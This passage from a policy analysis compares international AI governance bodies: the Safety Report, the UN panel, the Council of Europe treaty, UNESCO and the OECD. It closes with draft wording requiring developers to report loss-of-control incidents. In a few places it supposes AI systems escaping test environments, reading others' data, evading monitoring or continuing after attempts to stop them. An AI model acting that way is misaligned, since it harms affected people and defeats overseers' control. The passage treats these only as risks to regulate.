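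The writers also saved time by covering only the risks of general-purpose AI, leaving out its benefits and older tools such as facial recognition that already affect many people. They relied on published sources, some of which had not been peer reviewed because important AI research often appears outside journals. They had no way to use confidential information from companies or governments, so a developer could know about a dangerous capability in its newest model months before the writers did.

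There is some evidence that legislators have used the Safety Report. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion among policy specialists in July 2026. The discussion covered the incident reporting rules in California's SB 53. These rules deal with four categories of risk and draw on both the Safety Report and a report on advanced AI for the state. Participants also noted that the Safety Report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law, where they have led to further work on tracking risks.

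These short remarks come from unnamed people and concern categories, which are easier to borrow than obligations. "Misuse" and "malfunction" are also common enough categories that Chinese officials could have come up with them independently. The California example is more specific, but the 2026 edition cannot have influenced SB 53, which the state enacted in 2025.

The achievement credited to the 2026 edition is less specific. Participants in the same discussion thought that international forums were converging on a common set of risks, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and disruption of the labour market. They attributed this partly to the Safety Report and partly to the UN panel's first report. If they are right, diplomats can now spend less time arguing about which risks belong on the agenda.

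The Safety Report had only a one-year mandate at first, and Pouget and colleagues suggested three possible permanent hosts: the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council. They praised the OECD's record but considered its membership somewhat exclusive. They wanted the UN to produce slower, broader assessments than the Safety Report, with governments helping to write them as they do at the IPCC, but the UN chose almost the opposite.

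### How the UN chose its panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI began as a recommendation from the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, according to Minkara, a member of the UN's information centre in Washington. Governments accepted the idea in the Global Digital Compact, adopted in September 2024. On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly set up the Panel and an annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, without a vote.

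Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must publish a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary of existing research every year, and may add briefs on particular themes. Their remit excludes military AI, and what they write does not need government approval.

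Governments had argued over that independence. Developing countries wanted a limited channel for governments to guide the Panel's administration, and a larger part in nominating its members. According to CFR, richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise in which an advisory council would review the annual report. The final terms provide only for the Panel's co-chairs to hear governments' views in the General Assembly up to twice a year.

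Governments kept more control over membership. The Secretary-General had to hold an open call and recommend 40 names for the General Assembly to appoint. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, and candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest. More than 2,600 people applied, AP (2026) reported, and three UN bodies reviewed the applications. The 40 people chosen come from 37 countries, according to Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. Three countries, including the United States and China, therefore have two members each.

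The General Assembly appointed the members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, in a recorded vote requested by the United States. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records that Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian expert, citing his links to a state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject only him.

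Britain urged the new members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements. After the first report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the Panel had not settled how it understood, protected and demonstrated its independence.

The Panel's funding is another weakness. The General Assembly told the UN's staff to support the Panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources" and invited governments, companies and foundations to give more. The UN must make these contributions public, which should help outsiders notice if a donor becomes too important. But a body that relies on voluntary money can face the same instability as the Global Partnership on AI.

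### The first report and the Geneva meeting

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in person in Madrid in April 2026 and released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, less than five months after its members took office. The Panel's co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. Policymakers need evidence to act, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late.

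The Panel found few methods for controlling highly autonomous systems. It estimated that the length of the software tasks that AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months. It also found that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, according to NDTV's *UN Report Sees Enormous Potential Benefits And Big Risks From AI*. Other chapters covered the economy, human rights, children and the environment, so the Panel's scope is much wider than the Safety Report's.

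Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. The IPCC similarly avoids recommending policies, but its member governments approve the summary of its findings. A minister who dislikes the UN Panel's findings can truthfully say that her government never agreed to them. The Panel plans a fuller report for 2027.

The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, five days after the report appeared. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN members alongside companies, researchers and civil society. The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which means helping countries that lack computers, skills and institutions. Most of the other groups, which had no vote, put safety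 first.

The meeting's co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, were to write a summary rather than a negotiated text. Such a summary commits governments to no more than an OECD chair's statement does. Some participants in the July discussion called the outcome a glass half full and thought it gave poorer countries their first real chance to shape AI governance. Others found it abstract. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, said in Geneva that week that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

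The next meeting, in New York in May 2027, is a better opportunity for anyone seeking a policy. Its co-chairs must consult governments on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. These will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact at the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when governments may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. An advocate who wants loss of control among the priorities would need to persuade some delegations well before May.

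### Why the United States opposes global AI governance

In March 2024, under President Biden, the United States led the General Assembly's first major resolution on AI. More than 120 other governments backed the text on "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems. Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that the resolution passed without a vote.

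Under President Trump, American policy changed sharply:

| Date | American position |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI |
| August 2025 | Let the UN resolution creating the Panel and Dialogue pass without a vote |
| Late 2025 | Voted against a UN resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one in 2024 |
| February 2026 | Voted against appointing the Panel's members |
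| June 2026 | Rejected a global framework and promoted "innovation sovereignty" |
| July 2026 | Sent a White House adviser to speak at the Geneva Dialogue |
| September 2026 | Opposed global AI governance at the UN Security Council |
| November 2026 | Voted against a Russian draft resolution on the Panel and Dialogue |

American officials have given several reasons. In February 2026 Lauren Lovelace, a counselor at the US mission to the UN, said that AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". She thought the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also warned that authoritarian governments could use international bodies to spread their surveillance methods, and complained that the Panel's selection had not been transparent.

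The other main reason is economic. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, argued in June that governments should see AI as a source of growth, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He used the term "innovation sovereignty" to mean a country's ability to contribute to new technology, helped by partnerships among free-market economies. American diplomats discussing the military resolution objected to any step towards "centralized control over a critical technology", according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

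Some of these objections fit the Panel poorly. Its members summarise research and cannot regulate anyone, and two of them are American. The worry about later steps is more reasonable. Many governments want the Dialogue to lead to common rules, and a country whose companies lead the industry has the most to lose if a majority of 193 states writes them.

*Why the US shows little interest in global AI governance* (Global Times, 2026) offers a less flattering explanation, that Washington wants to keep the power to set the rules for itself and its allies. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in saying so, but Trump told the UN in September that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and meant to stay there.

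The administration still supports some international texts. In June it persuaded 34 other countries to sign a joint statement on the opportunities of AI at a summit of Pax Silica, its partnership on supply chains for computer chips and AI. Lovelace also spoke of working with "like-minded nations". American officials described the OECD in similar terms in 2019, so a modest proposal there has a better chance of American consent than the same proposal at the UN. A proposal that restricted developers could still face the same economic objection in either place.

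### What China and lower-income countries want

China presents itself as the champion of the countries that the American approach leaves out. In July 2024 it obtained a General Assembly resolution on helping developing countries gain access to AI, which 140 countries backed, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026). China asked the UN Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". At the Security Council in September 2026, China's representative also called for limits on AI and close co-operation on safety, according to *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), from the Russian technology site CNews.

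China is also building its own institution. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. Specialists in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise were sceptical, noting that no Western countries and few African ones had joined. They thought China had so far helped other countries more by releasing open AI models than by making diplomatic promises.

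Lower-income countries have practical reasons to put capacity first. The Panel found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, leaving about 10 per cent for all other countries. A government without engineers or computers cannot test a model, however good the safety standard is. The Group of 77, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries at the UN, therefore wants international rules that guarantee those countries a fair part in making the rules. The Group regretted that the United States had forced a vote on the Panel's members.

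The wide support of February did not last. In late November 2026 a General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57 to approve a Russian draft on support for the Panel and the Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The draft affirmed the UN's central role in discussing AI and opposed the monopolisation of AI by a few companies and states. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, although Russian reports give 42. Brazil, India and China voted in favour, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The full General Assembly is due to consider the text in December.

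Most opponents gave reasons other than hostility to the Panel. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft tried to influence the review of the Global Digital Compact before governments had properly discussed it. Canada, Australia and New Zealand raised mainly procedural objections. Zambia abstained because poor countries had no secure funding to take part in the next Dialogue. Even so, the Panel is now part of a wider dispute about who should run AI governance, and its members may find it harder to convince all sides that their findings are neutral.

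### What each design gained and lost

| Body | Control over the text | Speed | Governments involved | Effect on government decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Governments approve the summary line by line | Five to seven years per cycle | 195 | Findings enter national and international policy |
| Global Partnership on AI, before the merger | Experts, organised by centres in Montreal and Paris | Launched about two years after the proposal; few useful outputs | 29 members, including the EU | No clear example |
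| International AI Safety Report | The chair | Six months to the interim edition | 30 countries, the EU and the UN on the first advisory panel | Risk categories reported in Californian and Chinese law |
| UN Panel | Its 40 members | Ten months from the founding resolution to the first report | All 193 UN members may vote on appointments | No clear example yet |

The Safety Report and the UN Panel were fast largely because governments could not hold up the text, but this also gave governments less reason to stand by the findings. The American case suggests that this drawback may be smaller than it looks. The United States belonged to the IPCC when the first Trump administration refused any association with it, so the IPCC's line-by-line approval does not hold a government to the findings after a change of president.

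Panels that are independent of governments can still be subject to other influences, such as having a leader in common. Bengio chaired the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel. His role in both helps the two groups avoid contradicting each other by accident, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between wholly separate groups would be. Governments that think Bengio worries too much about catastrophe could discount both reports for that reason.

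Wide membership has done little so far to produce decisions. The most plausible examples of a traceable effect on decisions come from the Safety Report, which involved a few dozen mostly rich countries and gave its chair the final say. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the Safety Report had a head start of more than two years over the UN Panel's first report. Its narrow subject probably also helped, because a legislator drafting a law on advanced AI could use its categories with little change.

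The UN Panel plans several short briefs before its next annual report, including one on how well different AI governance instruments work. That brief would be closer to the choices officials face than a general survey of risks. If a ministry cited it when choosing between voluntary and mandatory incident reporting, researchers could trace a government decision to the Panel.

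## The Council of Europe treaty and the UNESCO recommendation

Two other organisations have produced AI texts differently from the OECD. The Council of Europe wrote a treaty that will bind the governments that ratify it, once enough have done so. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, wrote a non-binding recommendation for nearly every country.

The Council of Europe is separate from the EU. Founded in 1949, it has 46 member states and is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. Countries outside Europe can join some of its treaties, and some have joined its Budapest Convention on cybercrime. Council officials hoped that a treaty on AI could also attract members from outside Europe.

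### From a feasibility study to a treaty

In May 2019 the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, called for a study of whether a legal framework on AI was feasible. A temporary committee published the study in December 2020, before governments had negotiated any text, and argued for a new binding treaty. It favoured a "framework convention", which is rare among the Council of Europe's treaties. Stoyanova (2025) explains in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that such a treaty sets out broad principles and leaves governments wide discretion over how to apply them. The committee argued that detailed duties might be premature, that a looser text would attract more governments, and that rigid rules could obstruct innovation.

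A second committee, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, took over in January 2022 to negotiate the treaty. Its chair, Thomas Schneider, prepared the first drafts with the staff's help. The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2022) is dated 30 June 2022 and marked "Restricted".

Little happened for months after that, because the European Commission wanted to wait. It was to negotiate for all the EU's member governments, and the EU had not yet settled its own AI Act. According to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which is based partly on interviews, Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until they received a mandate in November 2022. Serious negotiation began in spring 2023. The committee finished the text in March 2024, the Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May,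 and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

The process took five years from the first request to adoption. The OECD adopted its AI Principles about one year after deciding to form an expert group.

### Influence without a vote

The Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* lists eleven non-member states that took part in the negotiation: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. These states had no vote, but Hoxtell found that the United States, along with the European Commission, dominated the talks and shaped the main provisions.

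The United States had influence over the text because members wanted a treaty with global reach, and that reach would have been much smaller without an American signature. The Biden administration saw an opportunity to agree with other democracies on how governments should use AI, and to strengthen its position against China. But Congress had passed no general law on AI, and American negotiators did not want to promise more than existing law allowed, so they asked for high-level principles limited to the public sector.

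Many European governments, including those of Germany, France and Spain, were willing to accept a less ambitious text in return for wide participation. This made little difference at home, because the AI Act would apply in their countries whatever the treaty contained, and EU officials expected that complying with the Act would also satisfy the treaty.

It is hard to establish who secured which words because the Council of Europe does not publish governments' negotiating positions, as its staff confirmed to Stoyanova in April 2025. Hoxtell's interviews provide some of the missing information, but officials who describe a negotiation afterwards may overstate their own success.

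### Civil society outside the drafting group

Sixty-eight representatives of civil society, universities and industry took part in the formal process and could speak in its plenary sessions, but governments excluded them from the group that drafted the text. The drafting group's papers were confidential, so even organisations with observer status could not consult their own members about them. GPD, a digital rights group, was an observer to the committee. Its *First thoughts on the revised zero draft* (April 2023) notes that all its comments came "solely" from public documents.

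Officials told Hoxtell that a closed group would work faster and that governments would speak more frankly in it, since someone had been leaking their positions. Schneider complained about the leaks at a plenary session and argued that delegates needed to take positions without being quoted in public. Stoyanova cites a press report that the United States obtained civil society's exclusion, while Hoxtell attributes it to governments in general. The decision was hard to reconcile with the committee's terms of reference, which required meaningful participation by civil society.

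Campaigners still had some effect. Hoxtell credits them with the requirement to assess AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and with wording in the treaty's explanatory report. But they often received drafts too late to study them properly. They also repeated their written comments aloud in the plenary to make sure delegates had noticed them.

The rule also excluded companies, but this mattered less to them. Meta, Microsoft and IBM were among the participants, and business representatives realised early that the treaty would create few new obligations for them. Their attendance at plenary sessions fell considerably after the July 2023 draft. At the OECD, by contrast, civil society had sat with government delegates in the group that scoped the AI Principles, although it held few seats.

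### The compromise on private companies

Governments argued most about whether the treaty should cover companies. The EU wanted it to apply to them by default, but to let each government exempt its own companies. The United States would accept duties only for public bodies and for companies acting on their behalf, and Britain, Canada and Japan supported the US position.

The final text, published by the Council of Europe (2024), requires governments to apply the whole treaty to public authorities and to companies working for them. For all other companies, a government must "address risks and impacts" and declare how it will do so. It can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations to those companies or take "other appropriate measures", which can be administrative or even voluntary under the explanatory report.

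Hoxtell describes this as a victory for the American "opt-in" model. That is mostly right, but a government cannot opt out altogether, because the duty to address the risks is binding. Stoyanova compares it to European human rights law, under which a state may have to protect people from private companies even though the law does not bind the companies. She adds that the two options are hard to tell apart in practice.

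So far, Norway and the EU have declared that they will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies, the EU through its AI Act. Ukraine declared that it will take other measures but did not specify them. The remaining signatories, including the United States and Britain, do not have to make a declaration until they ratify the treaty.

PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, was unhappy with the result. One of its committees regretted that the draft did not cover public and private actors equally and wanted member states to apply the treaty fully to companies when they ratified it. Civil society groups went further and argued that most of the risks came from the private sector.

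### What the negotiators removed

A comparison with the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2023) shows how much the wording changed in fourteen months:

| Subject | Draft of January 2023 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Covered "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors" | Covered fully only when acting for public authorities |
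| Human review | A right to human review of AI decisions that affect human rights | Procedural safeguards in line with existing international and national law |
| Dealing with a machine | A right to know and, where appropriate, the option of a human instead | Governments "seek to ensure" that people are told, as appropriate |
| Safety | Governments ensure that there are adequate requirements for safety, security and robustness | Governments take measures, "as appropriate", to promote reliability |
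| Security exemptions | National defence | National defence and the protection of national security |

The most important change for AI-safety policy was to the article on safety. The draft had a "Principle of Safety" that required governments to have rules for the design and development of AI systems. The final article, "Reliability", calls for measures that "could include" requirements on quality and security. A government could comply by running a programme that encourages good practice.

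Much of the change came in July 2023. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which the chair prepared after governments had read through the earlier draft, no longer regulated companies directly. It also dropped the general right to human review. The right to know that one is dealing with a machine was removed later.

The comparison makes the governments' concessions look larger than they were, because governments had never agreed to the January draft. The chair and his staff proposed it, and a chair who expects delegations to weaken his text has reason to start with a strong one. Some useful provisions also remained, including a requirement that governments assess whether certain uses of AI call for "a moratorium or ban", although each government decides for itself.

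The final text also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Officials had resisted strict rules on research because they feared these would hinder innovation. The treaty would probably not cover an AI model that behaved dangerously but harmed nobody outside the laboratory, though it might cover one that broke out of a test environment and read other people's data.

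### National security

The two main negotiators changed places on national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, and the EU did not.

The Americans reasoned that any government could eventually apply to join. If the treaty bound intelligence agencies, a government such as China's could not gain the prestige of membership while using AI to violate rights at home. They also thought that democracies writing a global standard should not excuse themselves from it.

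The Commission could not agree, because its mandate did not extend to national security. EU governments had just insisted on keeping security, intelligence and defence out of the AI Act, and would not accept a treaty that covered them. The United States eventually gave way.

Under the final text, a government need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests. Campaigners obtained a condition that such activities must be consistent with international law, including human rights law. The condition preserves governments' existing duties but adds no new ones. The treaty excludes defence altogether, so it does little to address severe harm from military AI.

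### Many signatures, one ratification

A government that signs a treaty expresses support but is not bound until it ratifies the treaty. The Framework Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three from Council of Europe member states.

The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, lists 20 states and the EU as signatories as of 23 October 2026. Fifteen of the states are members of the Council of Europe, and the other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified the treaty by then, so it was not in force.

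The EU completed its ratification on 15 May 2026, at a ministerial session in Chișinău (Council of Europe (2026)). The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. Because the EU is not a member, at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states.

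*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, suggests two reasons for the delay. The first is ordinary procedure, as a government may need a parliamentary vote, a legal review and new domestic rules. After North Macedonia signed in May 2026, the local news site Meta.mk reported that the country would next analyse how the treaty fitted national law. The second reason is political. Governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of industry and security, and may not want other countries to review their choices while competitors accept no such review.

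American ratification is very unlikely under President Trump, whose administration opposes global AI governance. The compromises made to bring the United States in may therefore have secured only its signature. Undoing them would be hard, because an amendment would require persuading the other governments to reopen the text.

### UNESCO's recommendation

UNESCO's members decided in November 2019 to prepare a text on the ethics of AI. UNESCO appointed 24 experts, who wrote a draft in 2020, then consulted the public and held regional meetings. Government representatives negotiated the text in two rounds in the spring and early summer of 2021, and UNESCO's 193 members adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence that November. Hoxtell counts 194 members because the United States, which had left at the end of 2018, rejoined in 2023.

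The United States took part in the Council of Europe's negotiation but was absent from UNESCO's, while China was a UNESCO member throughout. The Recommendation covers more subjects than the treaty, including culture, gender and the environment, and some of its language is more direct. It states, for example, that AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. Governments with large surveillance programmes accepted that sentence, but they might have fought it much harder in a binding text.

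UNESCO uses readiness assessments to try to turn these general statements into work for ministries. When a government agrees to one, a local team answers a long questionnaire about the country's laws, society, research and education, economy and technical infrastructure. The team consults officials and outside groups, then writes a report with recommendations. Dozens of countries have started or completed an assessment, but even a completed report does not show that a ministry acted on it.

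Chile is one of the better examples. Its assessment, completed in 2023, gave officials an organised list of gaps shortly before the government published a revised national AI policy and sent an AI bill to Congress in May 2024. But the bill sorts AI systems by level of risk, much as the EU's AI Act does, so the EU probably influenced its content at least as much as UNESCO did.

The Council of Europe has a comparable tool called HUDERIA, which it developed with Britain's Alan Turing Institute to support the treaty. It is a voluntary method for assessing how an AI system might affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments can use it without signing the treaty. Thirty countries took part in a training session in June 2025, when no government had ratified the treaty.

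### Does a binding form cost substance?

The three organisations' main texts on AI compare as follows:

| | OECD Recommendation | Council of Europe treaty | UNESCO Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Political commitment | Binding on those that ratify, once in force | Not binding |
| Support | Nearly 50 Adherents | 20 states and the EU signed; only the EU ratified | Adopted by 193 members |
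| Time from first mandate to adoption | One year | Five years | Two years |
| Addressed to companies | Yes | Only through governments | Yes |
| Follow-up | Committee reports on Adherents as a group | Each government reports to the others | Reports to UNESCO; readiness assessments |

Critics of the treaty argue that governments weaken a text when they know it will bind them. The successive drafts are good evidence for this. Stoyanova, who reviewed the public versions, concludes that negotiators lowered the concrete level of protection. The OECD and UNESCO could address companies directly because their texts are not binding.

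However, the binding form was probably not the only cause, since the EU's AI Act is also binding but is far more detailed and applies directly to companies. The Council of Europe was trying to write binding rules that would also suit the United States, Japan and countries with no AI law. A treaty among fewer governments could have been stricter. Access Now and other campaign groups preferred stricter rules, but most negotiators chose to include more countries.

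Stoyanova also disputes that general language always means weak obligations. Governments that ratify the treaty must adopt or maintain measures to protect human rights throughout an AI system's life, and the treaty's principles can help courts apply older human rights law to AI. For instance, a judge in Strasbourg could use the treaty to interpret the right to privacy. The OECD's Principles could also inform such a ruling, but they create no obligations that a court could enforce.

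The other argument for a treaty is that it creates a permanent forum for continuing the work. Once the Framework Convention enters into force, the governments that have ratified it will form a Conference of the Parties, which can recommend how to interpret the text, consider amendments and hold public hearings. Each government must report to the Conference within two years of joining, and periodically afterwards, on what it has done about public bodies and companies. At the OECD, by contrast, the digital committee writes one report on all Adherents, and a government can decline to answer the questionnaire.

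The conference will not be a court and cannot impose penalties. Its value will depend on rules that its members must adopt by consensus within twelve months of the treaty entering into force. The first governments to ratify will therefore decide how much each member must disclose and how far civil society can take part. Hoxtell points out that strict reporting rules would make the treaty more useful but could deter governments that have yet to join.

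None of this machinery exists yet. Portfolio reports the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh's argument that the treaty is, for now, "expressive hard law", which has the form of binding law but works mainly as a signal. Governments improve their reputations by signing and postpone the other commitments. The law of treaties does require signatories not to defeat a treaty's object and purpose before they ratify, but a government that did nothing would probably meet that obligation.

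The EU's ratification does little to answer Jimoh's point. The EU will carry out the treaty through a law it had already passed, and Downs, Rocke and Barsoom thought this kind of compliance proved little. Ratification by a country without an AI law would be a better test. If that country then passed rules on public bodies' use of AI and had to defend them before the conference, the treaty would have achieved something that a recommendation rarely does.

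Advocates who need results within a year or two would therefore do better with a non-binding text. A treaty is better if they can wait for ratifications and want duties that a later government cannot quietly drop.

### Governments outside Europe and North America

Both texts are presented as global in reach, but governments from Africa, Asia and Latin America had very different access to the drafting. Five Latin American countries took part in the Council of Europe's negotiation, and the committee's early research included case studies of Israel, Japan and Mexico. No African government took part in the negotiation, and neither did China or India. Japan had the clearest influence of any Asian government and used it to support the American position on companies.

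The Council of Europe has since looked elsewhere for countries to join the treaty, mainly in Latin America and Africa. A senior official promoted it to the African Union in Cairo in November 2024. Uruguay signed in September 2025, and Brazil, Cameroon, Chile, Ecuador, Ghana and South Korea have expressed interest in becoming observers. A government that joins now can help shape the conference's work, but it must accept a text that others wrote. If it is not a member of the Council of Europe, it must also help pay for the conference.

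In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) see a wider pattern in which Western governments and companies set the terms and other countries adapt to them. They note that the OECD's Principles and the EU's AI Act are gaining influence although most countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America had no part in writing them. Such rules may not suit a country that faces different risks or whose regulator has few staff.

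UNESCO's process avoids part of this criticism, because governments from every region could negotiate and had an equal vote. What they changed is less clear. The Recommendation gives attention to culture and the environment, much like the African Union's 2024 AI strategy, which lists risks to African values and environmental damage from AI among its main concerns. But European governments also care about the environment, and the experts may have included these subjects before the negotiation began. Comparing the 2020 draft with governments' written comments would show which regions asked for them.

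In 1977, after a series of corporate scandals, the United States made it a crime for its companies to bribe foreign officials. American companies then complained that foreign competitors could still win contracts by paying bribes. According to *Unpacking Compliance and “Leakages” in International Regimes* (Crippa, Malesky and Picci, 2026), those complaints played a critical part in the American push for an international agreement.

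In May 1994, the OECD Council adopted a Recommendation that called on governments to take steps against foreign bribery but did not require them to make it a crime. It also assigned a working group to monitor governments and set a review within three years. At the review, France and Germany wanted a treaty, while the United States feared that negotiating one would cause delay. A revised Recommendation in May 1997 combined the two approaches by setting deadlines for both national laws and a treaty. Governments signed the Anti-Bribery Convention that December, and it entered into force in February 1999.

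UNSW's *OECD Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials in International Business* lists the convention's three main obligations: governments must make foreign bribery a crime, investigate and where appropriate prosecute it, and stop companies from claiming tax deductions for bribes. Governments can do this within their own legal traditions, provided the results are equivalent, so no country has to copy American law.

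Peer review keeps the subject on governments' agendas. Officials from two countries lead the examination of a third. They send questions, visit the country, interview prosecutors and companies, and draft a report for the whole working group. The country under review can argue with the findings but cannot block them. Reviews have moved in phases from checking whether laws exist to checking whether they are enforced, with more weight on enforcement in Phase 3, which began in 2010.

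## A road map for making AI-safety policy routine

A government can sign a text on AI safety and then forget about it. The OECD's *Standard-Setting Review* (2021) describes legal instruments that committees had never followed up, or had followed up only once, in a report a few years after adoption. Adoption is therefore a poor measure of success. A policy has become routine when officials keep working on it without a campaign to remind them.

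### Signs that a policy is routine

An outsider can look for five signs:

- A committee discusses the policy at regular intervals. The OECD's regional development committee did this every six months for five years with a 2014 Recommendation on public investment, according to the OECD's *Progress Report on Standard-Setting Review* (2019).
- The programme of work and budget includes money for it.
- A named official is responsible for it, and somebody takes over when that official leaves.
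- A report is due on a fixed date.
- The work continues after an election brings in a government that did not ask for it.

The AI Recommendation as a whole shows most of these signs. It has a working party and a report due by May 2029, and it has outlasted two changes of US president. Its 2024 paragraph on overriding or retiring dangerous systems is in a weaker position because governments don't have to report separately on how they apply it.

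### Eight steps and what stops a proposal at each

| Step | Who decides | What usually stops a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the committee | Delegates, within the committee's mandate | Another committee claims the subject |
| 2. Win a sponsoring delegation and a Secretariat officer | A national ministry; OECD managers | No ministry has time for it, or the official changes jobs |
| 3. Use language already agreed | The drafters, then the delegates | A new term sends delegates home for instructions |
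| 4. Supply evidence | The expert group and Working Party | Too few cases, or cases from one interested source |
| 5. Enter the programme of work | The committee proposes; the Council approves the money | Other subjects take the staff time |
| 6. Pass the committee and Council | Every member that does not abstain | One firm objection |
| 7. Add a review date | The Council, in the text itself | Delegates choose a distant date |
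| 8. Start peer review | The Adherents, through the committee | Cost, and reluctance to face examination |

The choice of committee determines which ministries send delegates. OECD bodies on chemical accidents, consumer safety and major risks know more about accidents than the Digital Policy Committee does. But the digital committee is responsible for the AI Recommendation, so it is the natural place to propose an amendment.

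A proposal needs a delegation to sponsor it and a Secretariat officer to draft it. Advocates should get to know a second person in the delegation and in the Secretariat, since the work may take longer than a diplomatic posting lasts.

Many proposals can fail at the fifth step without attracting notice. The OECD found that committees had too few resources for work on their standards because they had left it out of their budget discussions, and that they tended to prefer new projects to maintaining old texts. The digital committee was an exception, with a section in its draft programme listing the legal instruments it planned to write or revise and the reports it owed the Council. Getting a proposal listed in that section is more useful to an advocate than a supportive speech by a minister.

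Before the AI Recommendation reached the Council in 2019, other parts of the OECD made more than 34 submissions on the draft. A sponsor who has spoken only to digital ministries may therefore face late opposition from trade or finance officials, and should show them the text before the formal consultation.

The reporting clause in the AI Recommendation follows the OECD's standard wording, which allows ten years between reports after the first. Most committees have chosen to report every five years, and the OECD named AI as a subject that may need much shorter intervals. A sponsor can cite both facts when asking for an earlier reporting date.

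Peer review, in which governments examine one another's conduct, can begin with a single country. In June 2018 the OECD's statistics committee discussed a review of how Mexico had applied a Recommendation on good statistical practice. For AI, the OECD (2026) has published *The OECD.AI Index*, which measures national AI capabilities and tracks how far governments have carried out the AI Recommendation. An index is easier to repeat than a peer review, but it does not require ministry officials to answer their peers' questions in person.

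### A worked proposal: reporting loss of control

Suppose an advocate wants developers to report serious loss-of-control incidents to a public authority. *The invisible side of AI governance* lists mandatory incident reporting among the "cheap asks" that campaigners sometimes neglect. The proposal also has precedents in two US state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require developers of the most advanced AI to report catastrophic incidents to government, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy*.

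The easiest legal form would be an amendment to the AI Recommendation. A weak version might read:

> Governments should encourage AI actors, as appropriate, to share information on serious AI incidents, including undesired behaviour of AI systems, with relevant stakeholders.

Almost every member could accept this, because a company could comply by publishing a blog post months later. A strong version might read:

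> Governments should require developers of advanced AI systems to notify a designated public authority within 72 hours of discovering a serious loss-of-control incident. Such an incident occurs when a system exceeds the limits set by its developer or operator and also enters outside computers, evades monitoring, or continues after an attempt to stop it. The duty covers testing and internal use, even if no harm results. It excludes behaviour that a test was designed to provoke and that the test contained. Authorities should protect sensitive details, warn other governments of continuing danger, and publish the number and type of reports every year.

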